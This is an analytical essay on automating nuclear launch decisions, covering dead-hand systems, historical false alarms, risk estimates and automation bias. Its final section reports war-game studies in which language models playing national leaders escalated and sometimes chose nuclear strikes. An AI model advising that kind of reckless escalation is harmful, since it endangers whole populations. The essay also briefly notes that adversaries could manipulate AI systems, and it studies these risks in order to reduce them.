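Little historical evidence exists on whether automation makes a threat more believable, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In it, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

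In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line and said whether they would support Britain crossing it.

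The first survey's wording stressed that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this from the other two because a real system might well have an override. They also showed the MPs both versions, in random order, to get more data from a small sample.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
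| Versions each person compared | One | One | Both |
| Effect of automation on belief in the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
| Effect on willingness to back down | Up; 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Up, but not significantly | Up; support for crossing the line fell about 9 points |
| Effect on fear of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

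The result for MPs matters most, because they are closest to real decisions, but it is also the least certain. A nine-point shift among 117 MPs is about ten people. The p-value is about 0.02, so by a rough calculation the true shift could be anywhere from near zero to about 17 points. A net shift of nine points is also compatible with up to 91 per cent of MPs staying on the same side. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz say only that "large percentages" of MPs and the public did not change their views. In the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public still supported crossing Putin's line.

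Making the nuclear threat explicit seems to have increased its perceived effectiveness more than automating it did. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, that respondents first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention using nuclear weapons. MPs rated the threat's effectiveness on a seven-point scale, averaging 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the explicit human-controlled threat and 3.0 after the automated one.

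Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment provides no way to distinguish between them.

Automation made the public less willing for NATO to cross the line, even though on average it gave them no better reason to give in. It raised their estimate of the chance of a launch if NATO crossed the line (p) by 12.3 points, and of a mistaken launch if NATO did not (q) by slightly more, so the gap between the two did not grow. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of accidents may persuade a target to back down. That makes sense only if backing down would lead Russia to switch the system off. Otherwise,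 people were probably reacting to how frightening the system sounded.

### Secrets, bluffs and malfunctions

A system cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, but Moscow kept Perimeter secret. According to IEEE Spectrum, it became an open secret only in 1993, eight years after it entered service. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), attributes the secrecy to Soviet officials' habits and their fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. He told KPBS (2009) that the Americans, by contrast, told the Soviets about their airborne command posts in order to deter them.

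Secrecy does less damage to the other half of the assurance argument, because Soviet leaders could wait more calmly if they trusted Perimeter, whatever Washington knew. Lowther and McGiffin claim that Perimeter eventually influenced the Americans too, who learned of the system and signalled that they would not directly target the Soviet leadership. They cite no document for this, and the United States may have had other reasons.

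A commitment to automatic launch can influence enemies only if they know about it, but they may not believe the announcement. A state that falsely claims to have automated its launch decision gets the same benefit from the threat as one that has done so, without the risk of an accident. Its enemies know this and have reason to doubt the claim. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, the state could hardly prove it by publishing the computer code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Enemies might also suspect a bluff because leaders rarely like to give up personal control over such an important decision.

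Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the target only has to think the claim might be true. They expect it to be most convincing from a leader who is losing a war or distrusts his own generals, and they note that spies and intercepted messages might help the target find out whether it is true. The algebra supports them up to a point, because a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a large concession. But the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent even when Putin kept control. If small risks were enough to make people give in, the human-controlled threat would already have done so. Presumably many respondents were also weighing the promise to defend Estonia and what Russia might demand next. The survey also described the system as real and switched on, so its results probably overstate the effect of an unconfirmed announcement.

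If a state really has made its retaliation automatic, a malfunction could launch its weapons when the enemy has done nothing. A leader who was bluffing or had kept the final decision could hold fire, but one who gave up that decision to make the threat credible could not. A state that only wants to ensure it can retaliate after an attack does not need to give up human control. It can use a backup that waits for nuclear explosions and then passes launch authority to an officer, who can still prevent the launch if free to refuse.

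### Deterring an attack and protecting a conquest

The risk of a malfunction also depends on what sets the system off. In its usual defensive form, a dead hand responds to nuclear explosions on its owner's territory, which are rare and hard to mistake for anything else. The system in the Estonia scenario would have many more chances to be wrong, because it would have to respond to NATO missiles and strike aircraft in the middle of a conventional war, near a border where military aircraft fly even in peacetime.

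The two kinds of threat also differ in what the target must give up. Leaving a nuclear-armed country alone requires very little sacrifice, whereas abandoning Estonia would break NATO's promise of mutual defence. Political scientists generally find that forcing a state to give something up is harder than deterring it from acting, partly because the retreat is visible and humiliating. Schwartz and Horowitz admit that their scenario is hard to classify, since Russia is both deterring NATO from intervening and pressing it to drop an existing commitment. The effect on Estonia's allies would be the same however it is classified. Automation would be protecting a conquest, whereas Yarynich claimed that Perimeter encouraged patience.

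### Why would a state with submarines need either?

A state mostly would not want automation for the sake of assured retaliation, because submarines on patrol can outlast a first strike and give a surviving successor time to take command. The submarines still need an order, which decapitation could prevent, but a government can solve this without a machine. O'Brien mentions letters of last resort, sealed instructions that a submarine's captain opens if the government at home is gone. Britain already uses them. Depp and Scharre would likewise have the United States strengthen its second-strike forces instead of building a dead hand.

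Submarines do much less to make a state's commitments believable. They allow a country to retaliate for an attack on itself, but they do not convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over someone else's territory. In 1961 President de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris, and hidden submarines would not have removed that doubt. A state that wanted to make such threats believable, to protect an ally or keep land it had seized, might be tempted to automate its response even if its own forces were safe.

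Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest way for a nuclear-armed state to avoid being trapped by an automated threat. Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because British MPs became somewhat more willing to back down even though Britain has nuclear-armed submarines. Secure forces remove a defensive motive for building a dead hand, but a state that has them may still back down when threatened with another state's.

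The assurance argument is strongest for a state that fears decapitation and has few submarines, or submarines that an enemy can track. According to the introduction to Schneider's interview with McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, another former American official, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. But even for Russia, assurance requires only a reliable way to get an order to the surviving weapons, and an officer can give that order.

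## How do launch on warning and automation make a crisis unstable?

A state that is ready to fire on warning makes its missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but it also gives its rival reason to fear a launch set off by a false alarm. In a crisis, each side has this fear and knows that it may lose its own missiles in their silos if it waits. Each therefore has a reason to fire a little sooner than it otherwise would, which gives the other more reason to do the same. Automation leaves less time for anyone to interrupt this cycle, and if a machine gives the launch order itself, there may be nobody in a position to interrupt it.

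### Reciprocal fear

Schelling set out the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). In his example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

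Schelling found that if both sides calculate calmly and know the same facts, their fear of each other does not turn a small chance of attack into a large one. In his first model, each side has some fixed chance of attacking without good reason, perhaps through madness or an accident. If either side's chance is high enough to make striking first the better choice for the other, both attack at once. Otherwise both hold back, and worrying about the other side's worries does not make an attack more likely.

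A spiral develops if each side's fear of attack makes it more likely to fire. Nervousness can have this effect on two people with guns, and a fallible warning system can have it on two governments even if everyone stays calm. Operators have to decide how much evidence of an attack is enough. In Schelling's example, an operator who demands more evidence is less likely to mistake seagulls for bombers but more likely to mistake bombers for seagulls. When an attack seems more likely, a sensible government accepts weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival accepts weaker evidence too.

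Whether the spiral dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side responds to a one-point rise in the other's chance of a mistaken launch by adding half a point to its own. If one side's chance initially rises by one point, the increases that follow shrink with each round, and that side ends up 1.33 points higher. If each side instead responds to a one-point rise with more than a point of its own, the increases keep growing.

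Even when the spiral levels off, both sides end up more ready to fire than they would be if they could agree on a stricter standard for launching. Schelling thought such an agreement would be hard to enforce because much of the standard consists of instructions that outsiders cannot inspect, such as how long to wait to be sure. He suggested that a rich state might do better to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system.

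### How much should an alarm count?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods. If a period is an hour, it gives a false alarm about every fourteen months. Let p be the chance of an attack in that hour before anyone has seen the alarm. Once the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is real is

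0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

If p, the probability of an attack before the alarm, rises from one in a million in calm times to 1 per cent in a crisis, the chance that an alarm from the same equipment signals a real attack rises from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after one alarm | Chance if a second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
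| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |

The right-hand column applies only if the second sensor is just as good, works independently and has had time to see the missiles. In calm times, its failure to detect any is enough to dismiss the alarm. In the worst crisis, there is still an even chance that the attack is real, so the check might not reassure people when they most need it.

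A leader then has to compare the costs of two mistakes. Let L be the loss the country avoids by launching before impact if the attack is real, and W the cost of starting a war by mistake if it is not. Launching looks better when the chance of a real attack is greater than

W / (W + L)

This is Schelling's condition for striking first in different notation. The threshold is about 95 per cent if W is 20 times L, and about 99.5 per cent if W is 200 times L. A leader who trusted the 99 per cent alarm would launch in the first case and wait in the second.

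Where a country keeps its weapons could entirely explain the difference between the two cases. If all of them are in silos that the enemy can hit, the country may lose its ability to retaliate by waiting, so L is large. If many are on submarines at sea, it would lose only part of its force, so L is small. In the example, the leader with vulnerable forces should launch on a single alarm once the prior chance of attack passes about 0.2 per cent an hour, while the leader with survivable forces can wait until it reaches about 2 per cent.

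A machine that launches at a fixed threshold has these judgements built into it. If its designers set it to fire when satellites report fifty missiles, they have in effect decided how likely an attack is, how bad a mistaken war would be and how much the country would lose by waiting. Even if those judgements suit the crisis the designers imagined, they may be badly wrong for the one that occurs. A person on duty can consider that relations are good, that the reported attack makes no military sense, or that engineers were working on the computer that morning. Depp and Scharre argue that automated systems often lack this grasp of context.

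A fixed threshold does have the advantage that fear will not lower it. But people would still decide when to switch the machine on, and they would probably do so in a crisis, when they were frightened. Designers could instead make the threshold depend on political tension, but then someone would have to assign the tension a number, and the table shows that this number can matter as much as any sensor reading.

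NORAD used to do something close to this. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already counted as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could have been enough to produce such a report. This is dangerous because, in the illustrative figures, the move from calm to crisis raises the chance that an alarm is real by as much as a second, independent alarm would.

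### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American ICBM crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the radars showed no attack either. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension with Moscow also helped, because it led some officers to doubt the warning from the beginning.

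The cause is still disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* blames routine testing of an overworked computer system. In both accounts, people mistook simulated or test data for a real attack.

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip that cost 47 cents. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs them from declassified documents that are not always consistent. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits were working. The chip inserted the digit 2 into this message at random.

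At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and PBS reports that ICBM crews received preliminary launch warnings. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2.28 because no sensor had detected anything.

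The alarm nevertheless lasted another half hour. At 2.37 a display at the Pentagon began to show 200 missiles, and later it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. According to a Senate report, every command post was convinced by then that the data were false. Even so, at 2.49 the duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and two minutes later a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. NORAD issued its formal "no" at 2.54. Real missiles launched from submarines near the coast at 2.25 would have landed long before that.

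The error returned three days later, after engineers had restored the computers' earlier configuration to try to reproduce it. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although its officers had good reason to distrust the display. A White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), notes that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

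Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop does not guarantee much. Operators gave weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack. He blames the procedures more than the technology. The people who wrote them assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and this assumption also shaped the operators' judgement. Historians have not settled which alarm led to the 3 a.m. telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, while Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980, when the alarm came in the middle of the night in Washington.

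The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a much worse time, when the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was preparing a military exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Soviet satellites signalled five American missiles, an error that most accounts attribute to sunlight reflecting off clouds. The satellite system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

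Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning bunker that night, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had only minutes to decide. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that ground radars, which could have detected the missiles only some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

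Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war depends on what Soviet leaders would have done had he reported an attack, which he could not have known. At least three more command centres would have assessed the alarm before anyone could order a launch. If the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions, as Podvig believes, the worst likely result was a preliminary command, which would not have launched any missiles. Blair thought leaders with only a few minutes to decide would have retaliated. If Korobushin was right that they planned to fire as soon as sensors detected an attack, Petrov's decision not to report one mattered a great deal.

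In January 1995, Russian radars were working properly when they detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It looked as though it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. A missile from a nearby submarine would have left President Yeltsin almost no time to decide how to respond. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Russian officials watched the rocket fly away from Russian territory, and nobody ordered a launch. Barrett and colleagues call this the only case they know of in which an American or Russian leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning. Outsiders still disagree about how seriously Yeltsin considered it.

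### When two fast systems face each other

These alarms stayed on one side, but one state's precautions after a false alarm can look to the other like preparations for war. If the alarm of 3 June 1980 had come during a confrontation, Soviet intelligence could have detected American bomber crews starting their engines and a command aircraft taking off, without knowing that a faulty display had caused this activity. Korobushin already regarded American command aircraft as a sign that Washington was preparing to strike first. Soviet commanders could then have raised their own alert and perhaps sent the preliminary command, which American analysts could have taken as confirmation of the original alarm. The chip would have been the only malfunction, and everyone would have reacted sensibly to what they could see.

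Podvig thinks that sending the crews to their aircraft was arguably reversible and would not have escalated a conflict by itself. That seems right for a quiet night in 1980. In a crisis, though, both sides would be looking for signs of an attack and might accept weaker evidence of one. The sources that Barrett and colleagues cite indicate that NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, and that Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider striking first if an enemy attacks key parts of the warning or command systems. A satellite failure during a crisis could therefore make an attack seem more likely, when it should only make leaders less certain about whether one was under way.

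Full automation would turn one state's error into a war. If both states connected the illustrative warning system directly to their missiles and set it to fire on any alarm, with one false alarm per 10,000 hours on each side, a war would start by mistake after about seven months on average. Only one system would have to fail, because the other would respond correctly to the missiles the first had launched.

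A better design would require two independent sensors to agree. In theory, this lengthens the average wait from seven months to more than 5,000 years. However, the faulty chip in 1980 corrupted the message that carried NORAD's assessment to the other command centres, so more sensors would not have protected a machine that relied on that message. The Arms Control Association recommends keeping the early-warning system separate from the system that authorises a launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. This would slow the response, but it would stop a fault in the warning system from reaching the weapons without anyone looking at it.

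States also influence whether their rivals automate. A government that fears for its second-strike force has more reason to switch on a system such as Perimeter, Russia's "Dead Hand", and its enemies have an interest in keeping it switched off. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's (2020) summary of a 2016 RAND paper by Barrett lists steps Washington could take, including visible changes to American forces that would make Russia's second-strike force less vulnerable, and trying to make Russia less likely to activate the Dead Hand.

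### Estimating the chance of a war by mistake

An inadvertent nuclear war begins when a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing this risk. The most detailed public estimate comes from Barrett and colleagues, who modelled the steps from a false alarm to a launch by the United States or Russia. Their median estimate is a 0.9 per cent chance of such a war each year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent.

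The median is easy to misuse because the range is so wide. At 0.9 per cent a year, the chance of war over fifty years is about 36 per cent. At the bottom of the range it is about 1 per cent, and at the top about 97 per cent. Barrett and colleagues recommend paying more attention to ranges and trends than to specific values.

They had to make several large assumptions:

- False alarms arrive at random, at the rates the United States recorded between 1977 and 1983. Russian systems work much like American ones.
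- A crisis between the two countries most likely begins about once in fifty years, which amounts to counting only the Cuban missile crisis, and lasts between 13 and 30 days.
- In calm times both states wait for satellites and radars to agree. In a crisis, one kind of sensor is enough.
- Leaders might fire on a false alarm even in calm times. If they would do so only in a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 per cent.

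The chance that a leader would launch is the hardest number to estimate, because no leader has ever done it. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjust for the cases in which nobody launched. Because there is only one such case, the rocket of 1995, this method gives an average chance of one in three. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption and hardly at all from what is known about presidents.

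The estimate probably contains errors in both directions. Barrett and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the chance of a crisis, but they also left out many ways systems could fail. Since they wrote, the case for treating a crisis as rare has weakened. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a high-intensity conventional war between nuclear-armed states as a realistic possibility, given American tensions with China, Russia and North Korea. The false-alarm rates are also old, because NORAD has not published new ones since the mid-1980s.

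Even the old rates depend on what one counts. Barrett and colleagues use a rate of 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year. These conferences are the first stage of the American response to a possible attack. The Senate report that Podvig uses gives 1,500 to 2,000 a year for 1979 and 1980, of which fewer than 100 involved a possible threat to North America. Barrett and colleagues were presumably counting only conferences that called for some evaluation, but with counts this far apart, the public data constrain the model's inputs only loosely.

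Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long studied nuclear risk, estimated the risk of deterrence failing from any cause at about 1 per cent a year. This is weaker independent support than it appears, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rates from him. Their model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, because leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm. This comparison also depends on the model's assumptions, but less heavily than the risk estimate does.

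### The case for launching on warning

Launch on warning can make a deliberate attack pointless, because a rival who expects to hit empty silos gains little by firing at them. It lowers the rival's L in the earlier calculation, since striking first no longer saves the rival from those missiles, and the rival can wait for better evidence. But it also raises the chance of a mistaken launch, which the rival has to fear. Launch on warning therefore makes a crisis more stable if it reduces the gain from striking first by more than it increases the fear of an accident.

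This may well be true for a state whose forces are vulnerable. Such a state might invite an attack by promising to wait, and building submarines takes decades. Su and colleagues consider launch on warning destabilising, but they expect that some states may adopt it to preserve deterrence if they fear that AI is giving a rival an advantage.

The option can also be worth having even if using it would make little sense. Launching does not stop warheads already on their way, and retaliation saves lives only if it destroys weapons the enemy has held back, so L may be quite small once an attack has begun. But an attacker has to plan in advance and cannot be sure that the victim will reason this way. The United States can benefit from that doubt while leaving its president free to wait. However, the doubt is reasonable only if crews, sensors and procedures are ready for a real launch, and that readiness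 also makes a mistaken launch possible.

Schelling pointed out that the danger of an accident can deter aggression. If aggression raises tension, and tension raises the chance that a warning system will start a war, a cautious government has a reason to avoid provoking a crisis. The threat is believable because nobody has to decide to carry it out. But it works only by exposing both sides to a real risk of war, and it does nothing to deter a government that underestimates the risk or thinks its rival will back down first.

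These arguments are much weaker for a state with missile submarines, such as the United States. It accepts some extra risk of accidental war for a small gain in deterrence. Defenders of launch on warning can reply that submarines may not stay hidden. Some analysts have speculated that swarms of underwater drones could track them, but the Arms Control Association notes that several of the technologies needed are still immature. If submarines became easy to find, the case for launch on warning would be stronger, but the posture would also be more dangerous, because every state's L would rise at once.

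The most reassuring argument is that people caught every known false alarm. The system had several checks, and enough of them worked each time. Officials also fixed some of the faults. After 1979 they stopped training tapes from running on the main warning computer, and after 1980 NORAD changed the format of the message that had carried the false numbers.

This record deserves some weight, but it is short. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out only an annual risk above 8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Extending their count to 2026 lowers the limit to about 6 per cent. Counting alarms instead of years is even less informative. If the alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 and the two of June 1980 are five independent tests, five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent at the same confidence level.

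The known cases may also be a poor sample. NORAD told Senate investigators that computer and communications faults sent out false information two or three times a year, and nobody had recorded these faults before June 1980. Much less is public about nuclear-armed states other than the United States. A false alarm that had led to a large nuclear war might also have left few people to study it. Many people would probably survive even a large war and know that it had happened, so the peaceful years are still evidence, but they should be interpreted cautiously. Schelling compared a government that gets through a crisis safely to someone who survives a round of Russian roulette and should not conclude that the game is safe.

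The record of false alarms comes from systems in which people could question an alarm. No rule told Petrov to disregard a warning of five missiles, and in June 1980 SAC had to hear from NORAD that NORAD's sensors showed nothing. A defender of launch on warning can reasonably cite these successes, but they support automatic launch much less.

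## What does AI add to the risk, and what could it reduce?

AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even if it has no role in ordering a launch. Warning software may classify a harmless event as an attack, leaders may trust bad advice from AI too much, and better surveillance may convince a government that a rival can find its retaliatory weapons. AI could also reduce the risk by catching errors that people miss and giving leaders a few more minutes to decide, though the extra time helps only if they are free to wait.

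### Warning systems with little to learn from

No country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so developers have to train warning software on simulated attacks. The software learns the simulation's assumptions about how many missiles an enemy would fire, from where and in what order. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have good reason to attack differently.

The same difficulty affects testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, engineers would need to see it detect about 300 real attacks in a row. False alarms are easier to measure, because every hour without an attack is a test. A system that ran for 30,000 hours (about three and a half years) without a false alarm would probably have a rate below one in 10,000 hours. But most of those hours would be peaceful, and in a crisis the system might have to cope with jamming,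 damaged satellites and salvos of conventional missiles.

Some past false alarms came from events the warning system was not prepared for, such as sunlight on clouds in 1983 and a scientific rocket in 1995. Written rules can also fail on such events, but a learned model has a particular weakness in that it may assign an unfamiliar object to one of the categories it was trained on, with a high confidence score.

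Even systems with long service misidentify targets. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed, contributing to three deaths. They also blame the established practice of favouring the automated settings. The Patriot had already been used in a war in 1991, and no nuclear warning system has had a comparable test.

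An enemy may also try to deceive the software. Researchers have repeatedly shown that changes people can't notice in an image can make a learned model mislabel it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Geist and Lohn, which raised the possibility that adversaries could subvert military decisions by manipulating AI systems. It would be very hard to fake the heat of a hundred rocket engines for a satellite and their flight paths for a radar. Software that interprets photographs or summarises intelligence reports is easier to deceive, and its output could still affect how seriously officers take an alarm.

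A model's confidence score can mislead. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a 99 per cent probability that an attack is under way. That may be accurate for the training data, but the model would show the same score however rare real attacks were. If the real chance of an attack in a given hour is one in a million, the same evidence implies a probability of only about one in 10,000. If the chance is one in a hundred, it implies 50 per cent.

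Engineers can correct the score only by including their own estimate of how likely an attack was beforehand, which is a political judgement. An officer with a few minutes to act may not know what estimate they used. A bare percentage would have given Petrov much less to question than a count of five missiles, which let him ask whether an attack that small made sense.

### Advice that people trust too much

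A person could catch these errors, but only if they actually review the software's conclusion. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, can lead people to act on a false alert or to miss a real danger because the machine gave no alert. Some people have the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

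Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to measure how readily people defer to advice. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some or all of the identifying features obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the algorithm or analyst had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was right.

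People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice, but this figure understates the advice's influence. Only two answers were possible, so if right and wrong recommendations were equally common, the adviser agreed with people's first answer about half the time and gave them no reason to switch. If people hardly ever switched in those rounds, they switched in roughly 46 per cent of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed with them.

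Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well when practising.

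Switching to follow advice is a bias only if the advice does not deserve that trust. The volunteers also had nothing at stake and no military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) addressed the lack of training by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

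This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers from a single introductory course, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training accounts for the difference. The cadets are also a poor guide to how a president would behave, because American presidents do not rehearse, while officers on warning duty practise constantly.

More accurate software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Nuclear warning would be an extreme case, because good software might be right for decades. An officer who has never seen it make a mistake has had no practice in spotting one. That officer has never seen a real attack either, so a sudden alarm might seem absurd. But scepticism alone does not stop people from reacting,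 as Strategic Air Command's response to a suspect display in June 1980 showed.

### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders and their staffs may also take advice from large language models. To study what that advice might be like, researchers have had models play national leaders or advisers in invented crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of imaginary nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. However, that game had no nuclear options, and the models in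 both studies are now long out of date.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three later models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared first strike. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme.

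Payne reports that models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21), which is the figure most often quoted from this study. He counts every game in which either side reached the rung for a limited nuclear strike or any rung above it. Two of the higher rungs are threats to destroy cities, which a model could make without having used a nuclear weapon. He seems to have found three such threats made before either side had used one. If those games never went on to a nuclear strike, models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent. The paper also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, so the number is easy to misquote.

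All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, in the first-strike scenario. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still very high rung, and the accident rule raised that choice to the top.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it reached the limited-strike rung in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that rung in every game and won three-quarters of its games. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem too cautious. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story, because only certain scenarios had one. The result still matters for nuclear advice, because a leader who receives warning of an attack always has a deadline.

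The models also never made a concession, although eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

The game encouraged this behaviour, though. A side gained ground by choosing a higher rung than its opponent, and threats against cities had their full effect only once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The prompts also encouraged it. In the first-strike scenario, they included the warning that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Payne did not run the same game with human players, so nobody knows whether people would have shown more restraint.

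Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger and simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and adding sentences to the descriptions produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a named nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

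Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

Much of the gap between this result and Payne's 95 per cent comes from counting games instead of decisions. An average game in Payne's study lasted nearly 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. Reaching 95 per cent would take a chance of about 9 per cent per decision. The models were therefore still more willing to use nuclear weapons in Payne's game, as one would expect when the rules rewarded escalation and the opponent was escalating too.

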